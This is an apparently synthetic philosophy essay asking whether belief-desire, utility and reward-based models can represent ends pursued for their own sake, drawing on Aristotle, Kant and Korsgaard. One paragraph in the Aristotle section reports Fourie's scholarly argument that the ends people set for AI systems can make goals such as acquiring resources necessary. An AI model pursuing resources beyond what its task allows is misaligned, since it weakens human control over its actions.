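# Whether belief-desire models of rational motivation can represent non-instrumental ends

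## Ends, means and the models being judged

A belief-desire model explains or guides an action by pairing something an agent wants with a belief about how to get it. A man wants to catch the 8.15 train, believes that he will miss it unless he runs, and so runs. Philosophers, economists and programmers all build models of this kind, in which a desire, a goal, a utility or a reward fills the role of the want. Such models work very well for this man, because he runs for what running will bring about. But people also keep promises because they made them and go for walks that lead nowhere, and in these cases it is much less clear what should fill that role. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief-desire model can represent such purposes at all, partly because they use a few key words in different senses.

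### What counts as an end

An end is something an agent acts for the sake of, and a means is whatever the agent does or uses for that end. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) imagines himself as a plumber who repairs a dripping tap to afford his children's college fees. He cares about his children even while he is thinking only about the tap. Their good is a non-instrumental end because he does not pursue it as a means to some further outcome. A person can also want something both as an end and as a means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Only the wish for the child's sake raises a difficulty for a belief-desire model.

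Philosophers often use "means" to cover more than causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the room to light up, while playing one measure of a sonata is a means to playing the sonata because it is part of what playing the sonata consists in. This second relation, in which one action is part or all of what another consists in on a given occasion, is constitutive rather than causal. So "she did it for the sake of X" leaves open whether X is a later effect of what she did. Someone who holds back from yelling at a drunk in the street may want to avoid having rocks come through the window, or may hold back because that is what being civil amounts to at that moment.

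"End" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an action, such as lighting the room, or to a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum describes an older view of ends on which the means and the end are both things a person is doing: I am making the batter for the sake of making a cake. Here, an end can be either an action or a state of affairs. A modeller who begins by asking which state of the world the agent wants has already ruled out ends that are actions.

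There is more than one way to respond to something one values. Someone who values honesty can promote it by bringing about more of it, or respect it by acting as it requires now. They can't do both if telling one lie would prevent five others.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

"Intrinsic" is probably the most troublesome word in this area. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. The distinction between final and instrumental goods concerns whether we value a thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means to something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods concerns whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from another source. The proper opposite of "instrumental" is therefore "final", and a person can value as an end something that gets its value from elsewhere.

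Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. Tucker quotes the passage at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, and they might list it among the things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. So they don't want it only as a means. Yet Korsgaard thinks it absurd to call the coat intrinsically valuable, because nobody would care about coats if human beings didn't feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economics and symbolism.

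For modellers, keeping the two contrasts apart matters most in the case of pleasure. If we confuse them, anything that is good because it is pleasant looks like a mere means to pleasure. Suppose a woman dances and would stop if it became dull. Dancing may well be worth something to her only if she enjoys it, but it does not follow that she dances in order to get enjoyment. A modeller who writes "wants pleasure" has given her a different end, which a sufficiently pleasant pill would serve just as well.

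Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two contrasts but finds gaps in them. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He therefore doesn't value it for its own sake, but he doesn't value it for its effects either, and Korsgaard's scheme doesn't cover this attitude. Langton reserves "instrumental" for valuing a thing for the sake of its effects, which she treats as just one way of valuing it for the sake of something else. Her usage is worth adopting because people often act in a similar way, doing small things for the sake of something larger without expecting the small things to produce it.

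Langton also points out that how someone values a thing can differ from the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake, though it has only instrumental value, and a machiavel values another person as a mere means, though that person has value in herself. A model of the miser has to represent how he values money, so it should put money at the end of the chain, however foolish that is. The same point limits the force of an objection from Tucker. He argues that the coat cannot have final value, because whatever value it has depends on the value of something else, such as keeping warm, and that philosophers have mistaken sentimental value for final value in examples of this sort. If he is right, that would count against the claim that some final values are not intrinsic, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (1999), trace to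 Korsgaard among others, but it would not show that people want mink coats only to keep warm.

### Four forms of the model

Desire psychology is the everyday form of the belief-desire model, refined by philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that an account of this type identifies desire by its role alongside belief and requires no particular feeling. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* records that many philosophers use the word even more loosely, for any mental state that motivates. The thesis that all motivation requires a desire is named after David Hume, and Michael Smith is its best-known recent defender.

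A belief-desire-intention program, or BDI agent, stores its beliefs, its desires or goals, and its intentions as separate items that a programmer can inspect. An intention is a plan that the program has committed to. A typical BDI agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, searches a library of plans for one that suits a current goal, commits to that plan and carries out the next step. A delivery robot might have the goal that a parcel be in room 4, and drop that goal once it believes the parcel is there.

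A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility. Such a function exists if the agent's preferences obey certain axioms. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out the maximising conception of rationality, on which the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. An "outcome" is whatever the model ranks, which may be only the state an action leaves behind or may also include how that state came about.

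A reward function gives an agent a number at each step, and the designer wants the agent to maximise the total over time. A program learning a board game might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and find out by trial and error which moves tend to lead to wins. What it has learned about the effects of its moves takes the place of beliefs. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the reward hypothesis, roughly the claim that one can express any goal as maximising such a total.

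### Why the answer isn't obvious

A chain of means has to stop somewhere, and all four models allow for an end that isn't a means to anything else. The objection that they reduce everything to means, and so leave out whatever people do for its own sake, therefore fails as it stands. Desire psychologists recognise intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. The robot can have a goal without anything in its program explaining why, and the learning program does not seek reward as a means to something else. Even instrumentalism, which Fehige defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't, assumes that we have ends. Brunero (2023), discussing Tenenbaum, says that any theory of instrumental rationality starts from some "basic given attitude", perhaps a desire or a preference, which sets the standard of success and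 which the theory itself does not assess.

Defenders of belief-desire models can always add a desire for whatever the person did, but this is a poor answer to the critic. If "desire" means any state that motivates, then a person who kept a promise had a desire to keep it. Saying so adds nothing to what we already knew about the person, and we could say the same of someone who kept the promise out of fear.

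The dispute is about whether non-instrumental desires can have the right content and whether they can correctly explain why a person acts. The problem with content is that the standard theory treats a desire as aimed at bringing something about, and a person who respects honesty may not be trying to bring anything about, or at least nothing that someone else's truth-telling would serve equally well. Perhaps a more careful description of what she wants would fix this. The problem with explanation can be seen in two people who each find a wallet and return it, one because it belongs to somebody else and the other because he wants to be the sort of person who returns wallets. A desire about one's own character would be enough to get the wallet returned in either case, but it is only the second person's reason, and attributing it to the first would make him out to be more self-absorbed than he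 is.

### Three standards for a model

The example of the two wallet-finders shows that the question "Does the model capture the end?" is too vague to answer. A model matches an agent's choices if it selects the same actions, matches the agent's reasons if it gives the agent's own reasons for those actions, and matches the agent's deliberation if it reproduces the agent's reasoning. There is a serious argument, about decision theory in particular, that we should not expect even a good model to do all three.

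José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that no interpretation of decision theory suits more than one of the three purposes people want it to serve, as Buchak (2009) explains in a review of the book. These purposes are guiding an agent who is working out what to do, assessing whether she framed the problem and reasoned as she ought, and explaining and predicting what people in fact do. The theory's formal core of utilities, probabilities and axioms can't serve any of these purposes until someone interprets it.

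What the theory can do depends on what utility measures. If utility just measures preference, and an agent's choices reveal her preferences, she can use the theory to make her preferences consistent. But it puts no real constraint on what she should choose in a new situation, and it can't explain her choices, because the utilities only record them. If utility instead measures how good outcomes really are, we can use the theory to assess a new choice. But the agent can't use it to deliberate, since she has access only to her beliefs about what is good, and for the same reason it doesn't explain what she does.

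The same conflict arises over which outcomes count as different. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the same options as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, people tended to prefer the gamble. We presumably ought to treat the two descriptions as one outcome when we assess these choices, but we have to keep them apart to explain the choices, because the wording changed people's minds. Bermúdez finds a further conflict over time. Someone deciding whether to go to a bar, knowing that she will want to drink once she is there, can decide only by her present preferences, whereas an observer who assesses or predicts her conduct treats her as one agent across the whole evening.

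Bermúdez also claims that the three jobs depend on one another, so a theory that fails at one fails at all. Buchak finds his first claim mostly convincing but doubts this one. Frederic Schick amends the theory to include how an agent understands an outcome, alongside her beliefs and desires. Bermúdez himself says the amended theory can guide action but can't support assessment, which shouldn't be possible if failing at one job meant failing at all. That looks like a good objection. Success at one job is still poor evidence of success at another, which is enough to motivate separate standards.

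The three standards don't correspond exactly to Bermúdez's three jobs. Matching deliberation is close to guidance. Bermúdez groups explanation with prediction, but they need separating here because a model can easily match an agent's choices without capturing her reasons. If we infer her preferences from her behaviour, then virtually anything she does will count as maximising expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and her actual reason need not appear in the model. None of the standards corresponds to assessment, since a model can represent the miser's end faithfully without implying that it is worth pursuing. Which standard a model should meet depends on its use. Matching choices may be enough to forecast what someone will do in familiar circumstances. But two models that fit all of her past choices can predict different choices in circumstances nobody has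 observed, and then it helps to know her reason.

### Three cases

A woman wants to ask her friend something, and the friend's door is closed. She knocks and waits for an answer before going in. She does this out of respect for her friend's privacy, because it is her friend's room and her friend gets to decide who enters it. She has no particular reason to think she would be interrupting anything, and her friend would probably forgive her for walking in. She isn't knocking to stay on good terms.

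A pianist plays a sonata through for its own sake. She is alone and has no concert coming up. She enjoys playing, and it usually leaves her calmer, but she isn't doing it to calm down. She means to play the piece to its end, but reaching the last bar isn't why she plays.

The third person is a research mathematician trying to do mathematics well. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* discusses this case at length, using Terry Tao's account of good mathematics. Some of her aims are easy to list, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear exposition. Tao thinks that good mathematics also depends on how a piece of work builds on earlier achievements or encourages later ones, and he speaks of an "undefinable sense" that a piece of mathematics is on to something. The mathematician relies on that sense when she decides which problem to take up next, or whether to spend another month on a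 proof that already works.

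## Aristotle on actions done for their own sake

Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by contrasting activities that leave a product with those that don't. Shipbuilding leaves a ship, for example, while playing the piano leaves nothing once the pianist stops. This contrast is a natural place for a critic of belief-desire models to begin.

### Making and doing

Aristotle writes that some ends are activities and others are products separate from the activities that produce them. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel and strategy at victory. When an activity has a separate product, the product is better than the activity because the activity is done for its sake. Such ends also form chains. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves strategy, so the general's end ranks above the bridle-maker's.

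Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes making, which has an end other than itself, from doing, or action in the strict sense, which does not, since "good action itself is its end". Aristotle adds that a thing someone makes, unlike acting well, is an end only in a limited way. A bridle, for example, is the end of bridle-making, but people want bridles in order to ride.

For Aristotle, the end of action is to act well, which is more than getting the thing done. His remark that in a craft someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident helps to explain this. A potter who spoils a pot deliberately may still be an excellent potter, but a man who cheats his friend deliberately is not showing excellence in justice. This is because the potter can use his skill for any purpose, including making a bad pot, while justice already includes a purpose.

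*Notes Toward Complete Thyself* records J. O. Urmson's objection that people don't always practise a craft for the sake of its product. He is surely right. Somebody might throw pots every weekend because they love the work, and give all the pots away. The distinction therefore works better when applied to a person's end on a given occasion than when used to classify whole activities, such as pottery or music. A modeller can't tell from the words "throwing a pot" whether the pot is the end.

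Artefacts have ends too, but only because people give them ends, since nothing in wood tends towards being a bed. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as such artefacts and argues that the ends people impose on these systems can make goals such as acquiring resources necessary, much as a house requires bricks. Fourie concludes that we should manage these goals and not expect to eliminate them.

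### Complete activities and processes

In Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle also distinguishes complete activities from processes. His test is whether "is doing" and "has done" are true at the same time. Someone who is seeing the harbour has already seen it, but someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and once she has built it she is no longer building it. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, gives the example of someone who is walking to school but hasn't yet walked there.

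In Book X of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explains the difference by looking at parts. Fitting a temple's stones together and fluting its columns are different in kind from each other and from making the temple, and each is incomplete because it makes only a part. Making the temple is complete only at the final moment, or over the whole time it takes, but seeing is complete at any moment because it lacks nothing that a later moment could supply. Speed is another sign of the difference, since we can walk or become pleased quickly, but we can't *be* pleased quickly.

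Whether the pianist passes the test depends on how we describe what she is doing. As soon as she is playing the piano, she has played the piano. But halfway through the slow movement, she is playing the sonata and has not yet played it. Its movements also differ in kind, as fluting the columns differs from fitting the stones in building a temple, and she could play the sonata too fast. So playing the sonata is a process, even though she plays it for its own sake.

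The pianist wants to play this particular piece, which has a last bar. Scales wouldn't do as well, so she doesn't want only to be playing. I think an action can have a finishing point without being done for the sake of what exists at the finish. Moving the pianist straight to the last bar would deprive her of what she sat down to do, whereas a builder who was given a finished temple would have what he was working for.

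Many of the acts that Aristotle counts as doing are also processes. Returning a deposit, for example, takes time and is over when the owner has the money back. We can use the test for completeness to see how an action unfolds (a subject that later became important to Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Thompson), but we still have to ask what the agent is acting for.

The pianist's pleasure isn't a product of playing either. Aristotle says pleasure completes an activity like the bloom of youth on people in their prime. He also thinks different activities have different kinds of pleasure, so nobody can have a musical person's pleasure without being musical. If he is right, the pill that seemed to pose a problem for the example of the woman who dances could not give her the pleasure of dancing. Her enjoyment also affects how she dances. Aristotle says that people who enjoy geometry become better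 at it, while people who love the flute lose track of an argument when they overhear someone playing.

### Choosing an act for its own sake

Aristotle is more concerned with just, generous and brave acts than with music, and for these he requires more than doing the right thing. He arrives at this requirement by considering an objection to his claim that we become just by doing just acts. The objection is that anyone who does just acts must already be just, as anyone who writes grammatically is already a grammarian.

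Aristotle replies that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or because somebody told him what to write, while a grammarian produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue, by which Aristotle means a settled excellence of character, requires still more. A well-made shoe is good whatever the shoemaker was like, but a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little here and the other two conditions count for everything.

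Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, imagines an unjust man who distributes resources exactly as justice demands, but does so to curry favour with people in power. Some commentators would say that his act is just only in a loose sense. Hirji argues that the act is genuinely just, though he doesn't perform it justly, and that Aristotle's comparison with grammar would otherwise have no point. This seems the more natural reading. A model that only matched choices would represent this man and a just man in the same way.

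The chapters on courage in Book III describe several kinds of such people. Citizen-soldiers hold the line to avoid penalties and reproach and to win honours. Professional soldiers hold it because experience has taught them that many alarms are false. Others are angry, confident after a run of victories, or unaware of how much danger they are in. For a while, all of them may behave just as a brave man does.

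A change of circumstances sometimes reveals whether someone does a brave act for its own sake. Aristotle recalls a battle at the temple of Hermes, where the professional soldiers fled once the danger became too great and the citizens died at their posts. He thinks the citizens most resemble the truly brave, but the battle doesn't distinguish the two. For that, we would need to know what the citizens do when nobody will praise or blame them.

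Aristotle's brave man stands firm "because it is noble to do so", or because it would be base not to. Aristotle says that the more virtuous and happy he is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because he knows he has more to lose. So a person can choose an act for its own sake without enjoying it.

### Ackrill's puzzle

Courage also raises the hardest problem for the account, which is how someone can choose an act both for its own sake and for a further end. J. L. Ackrill discussed this problem in *Aristotle on Action* (1978). A soldier holds a mountain pass to keep his city safe from an enemy, and it would be foolish to stand there if it made no difference to the city's safety. Yet if he is brave, he also chooses the act for its own sake.

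In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems committed to saying both that we seek nothing further from virtuous actions and, a chapter later, that we do gain something from practical activities apart from the action. Nobody chooses war for the sake of being at war, he says, and a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would seem "absolutely murderous".

One reply is that we can want a thing both for itself and for its results, as the father did who wanted his child to do well. Hirji reports that Jennifer Whiting, following Terence Irwin, allows for this by saying that one act can be a doing because of some of its properties and a making because of others. That removes the contradiction but leaves open how the two kinds of value are connected. If we simply add them, fighting keeps part of its value even when it is no longer needed. Suppose a messenger tells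 the soldier that the enemy has made peace. A brave man gladly goes home. If he still saw something worthwhile in fighting, he would be a little like the man who turned his friends into enemies.

Giving him a second goal, such as being a brave person, makes the problem worse, because peace would take away a chance to achieve it. He would also resemble the wallet-finder who wanted to be the sort of person who returns wallets.

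Whiting's own answer, in a 2002 article, is much better. She argues that choosing an act for itself means choosing it because of the features that make it the kind of act it is, including the good it is meant to do. She compares this to loving a friend for herself. A generous gift is meant to help somebody, so a person who gives in order to help chooses the gift for itself, while a person who gives in order to be seen giving does not. "For its own sake" excludes ends that are foreign to the act, and the safety of the city is not foreign to holding the pass. This also explains why the soldier can go home without regret once there is peace, since standing in the pass is then no longer the act he chose.

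My main worry is that this answer may apply to making as well as doing. Shipbuilding is the kind of activity it is because it aims at a ship, so a shipbuilder who works in order to produce a ship would also be choosing his work for itself. We would then lose the difference between making and doing. There must be some value in acting bravely or generously beyond the value of the result.

Hirji looks for that value by distinguishing virtuous actions from *acting virtuously*. A virtuous action is good because of the result it aims at, and even a bad person can perform one. Acting virtuously means performing such an action from good character and with a full understanding of why it is good. Acting virtuously is an end because it exercises practical reason excellently, which for Aristotle is part of living a good human life. Nobody can act virtuously without performing particular actions that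 aim at something else. In Hirji's example, a generous woman builds a house for someone because that person needs and deserves one. In building it for that reason, she also exercises her own capacities well.

Hirji argues that a virtuous agent can be motivated partly by the thought of her own happiness, but must also respond to the good of the action apart from what it contributes to that happiness. If she saw the house as her means to a good life, she would have misunderstood why it was worth building, and so would not be acting virtuously. This is Hirji's reply to the objection that such a motive is a roundabout form of egoism.

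The reply is convincing, but it means that she need not have the value of her acting in mind when she acts. A modeller who gave her the goal of exercising her practical reason would get her reasons wrong. Hirji's answer mainly helps explain why it is good for her to act as she does. Whiting's is better for describing what she chooses.

### Must an end be something to bring about?

We can say that the soldier fights both for the sake of the city and for the sake of the noble. Aristotle's usual expression for an end, "that for the sake of which", covers both. Philosophers who draw on him disagree about whether the agent is always trying to bring such an end about.

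*Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* defends an Aristotelian view on which agents act for reasons only if they act to achieve goals, and treats goals as end states. A hunting lion that sees a buffalo upwind crouches in the grass because hiding makes her more likely to eat the buffalo. Her desire sets the goal, and her perceptions guide her towards it. The author admits that raising the probability of an end state is too simple a test for having a goal, since agents often do things that make their goals less likely. Still, the view is very close to a belief-desire model, and it works well for lions and shipbuilders.

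O'Connell, by contrast, says that Aristotle's practical thought aims at action, and that the end of an action lies outside it in craft but within it in doing. The text favours this wider reading. Aristotle includes activities among ends at the beginning of the *Ethics*, and saying that the brave man stands firm because it is noble gives his reason without mentioning any later state.

Someone who prefers the narrower reading could say that the brave man brings about his own acting bravely. That is true in a sense, but standing firm constitutes acting bravely here, rather than leading to it in the way the lion's crouching leads to her meal. We can use "bring about" for both relations as long as we keep this difference in mind. The belief that guides the soldier is then partly about what courage requires of him now, and not only about what will result.

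Aristotle also notes in *On the Soul* that "that for the sake of which" can refer to a beneficiary as well as an aim. When the woman knocks on her friend's door for her friend's sake, the friend is the beneficiary, not something that knocking could produce. She also doesn't look for doors to knock on, just as the brave man doesn't look for wars to fight.

### Happiness as one end or many

Aristotle thinks that all our other ends are for the sake of happiness, by which he means living and doing well over a complete life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* lists three characteristics he expects of the highest good: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. But Aristotle also says that we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue even if nothing resulted from them, so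 the brave act need not be only a means to happiness.

One way to reconcile these claims is to treat happiness as an inclusive end, which has other ends as its parts. We would then act bravely for the sake of happiness roughly as the pianist plays one measure for the sake of the sonata. This fits Aristotle's claim that happiness is not one good among others, since if it were, adding even the smallest good to it would give us something better.

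On the rival view, happiness is a dominant end, a single activity that takes priority over everything else. The obvious candidate is contemplation, or understanding the highest truths. Aristotle says in Book X that it alone seems to be loved for its own sake, because nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating. Hardie, who introduced the terms "inclusive" and "dominant", argued in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965) that Aristotle had confused the two conceptions. He quotes a passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* in which Aristotle calls it a sign of great folly not to organise one's life in view of some end. But a person could organise a life around one activity or around a plan that made room for several.

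Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, finds problems with both readings. If the best end is the one that is never also a means, contemplation is best because it is useless, which is hardly a reason to admire it. The inclusive reading avoids this absurdity but doesn't fit Book X, where Aristotle ranks contemplation above practical activities, though it clearly doesn't contain them. Kim, in *The Two Categorizations of Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, describes a closely related conflict between Book I, which allows that some goods are worth choosing both for themselves and for something else, and Book X, which appears to treat these as mutually exclusive.

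Korsgaard's solution is to distinguish conditional from unconditional ends. We value conditional ends for their own sake, but only given that we are already living human lives, with bodies to look after and friends and fellow citizens around us. An unconditional end makes such a life worth choosing at all. Korsgaard gives contemplation the role that a good will has in Kant. In a story from the *Eudemian Ethics*, someone asks Anaxagoras why a person would choose to be born, and he answers that it would be to understand the heavens and the order of the universe.

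It isn't clear which reading is right, but a modeller who wants to represent a single brave or generous act doesn't need to settle that, or whether we deliberate about ends at all. If the inclusive reading is right, however, and happiness consists of friendship, courage, music and so on, a model can't list happiness as a further thing to want alongside these without counting them twice.

### What a model would have to express

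To satisfy an Aristotelian, a model would have to express:

- an end that is itself an action, together with a standard for doing it well;
- the difference between an action's having a finishing point and its being done for what exists at the finish;
- the way an agent can choose an act for itself while aiming at a result beyond it, without wanting occasions for such acts;
- the constitutive relation between what someone is doing and the larger thing she does it for;
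- the difference between two people who do the same just act, one because it is just and the other to curry favour.

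## Kant on principles of action and persons as ends

Aristotle asks whether a person chose a just act for its own sake, whereas Kant asks what principle she acted on. Kant thinks her principle can be wrong even when her end is harmless and her act achieves it. He also says that people themselves are ends, which sounds odd if an end is something we hope to bring about, since people already exist. To satisfy a Kantian, a belief-desire model has to represent both the principle a person acts on and this unusual kind of end.

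### Maxims and imperatives

A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant is sometimes careless in stating maxims, but Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a Reason*, holds that a full statement names both an act and an end, in the form "I will do this act in order to promote this end." The end belongs in the maxim because it can change our verdict on the act. For example, Kant condemns killing oneself to escape one's troubles. He asks separately whether a man with rabies, who acts on a different maxim, does wrong if he kills himself before the disease makes him dangerous to others.

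In Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price. He might do this because it is honest, or because a good reputation brings in customers. We couldn't tell his reason from his prices alone.

An imperative states what someone ought to do. A hypothetical imperative applies to her only if she has a certain end. "Practise your scales" is good advice for someone who wants to play the piano well, but it no longer applies if she gives up the piano. A categorical imperative applies to her whatever her ends are. An imperative's grammar doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "If you borrowed the money, pay it back" contains an "if", but it still applies to a borrower who stops caring about his debts. Kant counts advice about how to be happy as hypothetical, even though he thinks everyone wants to be happy.

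### Putting a maxim to the test

Kant's best-known categorical imperative tells us to act only on maxims that we can at the same time will as universal laws. Kant's own example is a man who needs money. He knows that he can't repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a definite date. The test goes as follows:

1. He states his maxim: when I need money, I will promise to repay it, knowing that I can't, in order to get the money.
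2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money does this as a matter of course.
3. He works out what such a promise would achieve there. Nobody would lend money on the strength of it, and people would laugh at it as an empty pretence.
4. He asks whether he could will his own maxim while also willing to live in that world. He couldn't, because he would be trying to get money by a means that no longer works.

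The man's plan fails the test because it works only if other people don't adopt it. He need not believe that his lie will weaken the institution of promising, and the conclusion doesn't depend on how unpleasant life would be without promises. If he refrained from lying because he feared for his reputation, he would make the same choice by quite different reasoning. To match a Kantian's deliberation, a model must therefore represent reasoning about a world in which everyone acts on a given maxim, as well as beliefs about what an act will cause in the actual world.

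Some maxims pass this version of the test but fail another. There could be a world in which nobody helped anyone else, but Kant thinks we can't rationally will it, because each of us has ends we may need help to achieve.

The test has well-known problems. Korsgaard says it works almost too well on acts that depend on a convention, such as promising. Universal abuse would destroy the convention whatever the abusers' ends, so practically every maxim of false promising fails, presumably including one whose end is to save a life. The test has more trouble with acts that depend only on the laws of nature, because killing a rival would still be an effective way to get rid of them even if everyone did it. A test with these problems can't be all there is to Kant's ethics, which is one reason to look at what he says about persons.

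### An end that nobody has to produce

Kant also tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means, roughly, our capacity to set ends for ourselves and to reason about them. The word "merely" is important because using someone as a means is sometimes permissible. A passenger may use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, because the driver has agreed to drive for a wage. The man who makes a false promise uses the lender in a way the lender can't agree to, since the plan depends on the lender not knowing what it is.

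In the *Groundwork*, Kant defines an end as whatever serves the will as an objective ground for determining itself. This definition does not require an end to be the effect of an action, although he defines a means as what makes possible an action whose effect is the end. He later says that humanity is an end that already exists, and that we should think of it negatively, as something we must never act against.

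The woman who knocks on her friend's door for her friend's sake fits this description well. If she were trying to maximise respect for privacy, it would make sense to barge in on her friend once to stop two other people from doing so. A model that gave her this goal would correctly predict that she knocks, but wrongly predict that she would barge in to stop the others.

Kant contrasts humanity with the two ends he says we have a duty to adopt and promote, which are our own perfection and the happiness of others. These duties leave us plenty of choice. Someone who helps at a food bank on Saturdays has not wronged everyone she might have helped elsewhere, but the man who lies to a lender can't make up for it by volunteering. The two kinds of end are connected, because Kant thinks we don't fully treat people as ends if we never help them with their own projects. But when we help people, we promote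 their happiness, not the people themselves.

Kant's interpreters disagree about whether to call humanity good. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, describes a reading by Joshua Glasgow on which "good" applies only to things that we want to preserve, promote or otherwise bring about. On this reading, humanity has a moral status but is not good. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, also prefers to speak of status. On his account, having humanity puts someone among those for whom our maxims must be universalisable. If Bader is right, persons belong in the part of a model that tests principles of action, not in its list of good things to weigh.

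Kant says that moral worth is incomparably higher than other values. Discussing this claim, the philosopher J. David Velleman says that parents who ranked their children in order of value would already be devaluing them, even the child ranked first. Applied to persons, this suggests that a model can't represent their worth just by giving them a very large number. Absolute constraints cause a separate problem when outcomes are uncertain. Kantians do need to explain what a doctor should do with two patients and one dose of medicine, but the doctor could draw lots without ranking the patients.

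### Choosing the whole action

In Korsgaard's example, Jack goes to Chicago to help his mother. A belief-desire model would explain the trip by saying that he wants to help her and believes that going there will do so. Korsgaard notes that Jack would probably be thinking about his mother's troubles, not his own desires. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz therefore say that his reason is the good that the trip would do. But a lioness who protects her cubs is also responding to something good about what she does, and she presumably doesn't ask herself whether their danger is a good reason to act. A person who acts for a reason, however, is aware that it is a reason. Both remaining explanations of Jack's action seem unattractive. Either his mother's need moves him just as the cubs' danger moves the lioness, or he is moved by the thought that he is doing something good, in which case he should think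 less about himself and more about his mother.

Korsgaard avoids this problem by distinguishing acts from actions. If Jack goes to Chicago to help his mother, going to Chicago is the act, and going there to help her is the action, which is what he chooses. His end is simply to help her. When he judges that the trip is worth making, he judges the act and the end together, and this judgement doesn't give him a further end.

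The same distinction answers the common complaint about Kant that acting from duty is cold or self-centred. Suppose a woman risks her life to save a friend because she thinks it her duty. Her end is to save her friend, and she sees risking her life for that end as her duty. A modeller who added "do my duty" to the woman's goals would make the same mistake as the critics, and would also get her reason wrong.

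Korsgaard supports her view with examples of bad explanations, such as that Jack travelled from Indianapolis to Chicago to buy a box of paper clips. We would say that this couldn't be his reason, although Chicago has paper clips. She concludes that an end explains an act only if it makes the whole action seem worth doing. The example isn't much help against belief-desire models, however, since an economist would say that the paper clips weren't worth the fare. The false promise is a better example, because a Kantian would reject the action as a whole even if it were an easy and effective way to get money.

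According to Korsgaard, Aristotle's account of action has the same structure. This gives her an answer to the puzzle about the brave soldier, who seems to act for the sake of his country, the act itself and the noble. On her reading, only the country's safety is a purpose. The soldier chooses to give up his life, at this moment and in this way, for the sake of his country, and "noble" describes the value he sees in that whole action. This fits Aristotle's remark that anyone can give money away, but that it is hard to give it to the right person, in the right amount, at the right time and for the right end. The main difference is that only Kant has a formal test for whether an action is worth choosing.

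This reading can cause confusion about non-instrumental ends, because on Korsgaard's view people choose every action for its own sake. The shopkeeper who charges fair prices to attract customers has chosen that whole action as something worth doing, but his fair prices are still only a means. The contrast that matters for belief-desire models is within the action, in how the act relates to its end. In Korsgaard's example, dancing is itself a man's end if he dances for the sheer joy of it, but not if he dances for money or to dodge bullets. So a model has to represent separately whether the act is a means and whether the agent thinks doing it for that end is worthwhile.

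Korsgaard also makes the stronger claim that Jack's trip embodies his judgement, much as a spoken sentence embodies a thought, and that the judgement isn't an earlier mental state that causes the trip. If she is right, no pair of mental causes could be his reason. But her distinction between acts and actions doesn't depend on this stronger claim. Jack could choose the whole action, and his choice could still cause him to buy the ticket.

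### The rule about means

Instrumentalists accept only one rule of practical reason, which is to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that this rule can't be the only one, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt those ends.

Korsgaard's argument in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) relies on the idea that a rule must be one people can break. She imagines a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of vinegar that she takes to be vodka. The woman is mistaken but not irrational, because her action makes sense given what she believes. Now suppose that a person's end is just whatever he wants most at the time. A man says he wants to save his tooth, knows he has to see a dentist, and stays at home. We would have to conclude that he wanted to avoid the drill even more, or that he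 didn't really believe he needed a dentist. In neither case has he failed to take the means to his end. Nobody could ever break the rule that we ought to take the means to our ends, and telling the man that he ought to see a dentist would only be a way of predicting what he would do if he understood his situation.

If the man has failed by his own standards, saving the tooth must be his end even though he wants more strongly to avoid the drill. Korsgaard thinks this is possible only if he has committed himself to saving it as something he has reason to do. He would then need a principle about which ends to have as well as the rule about means.

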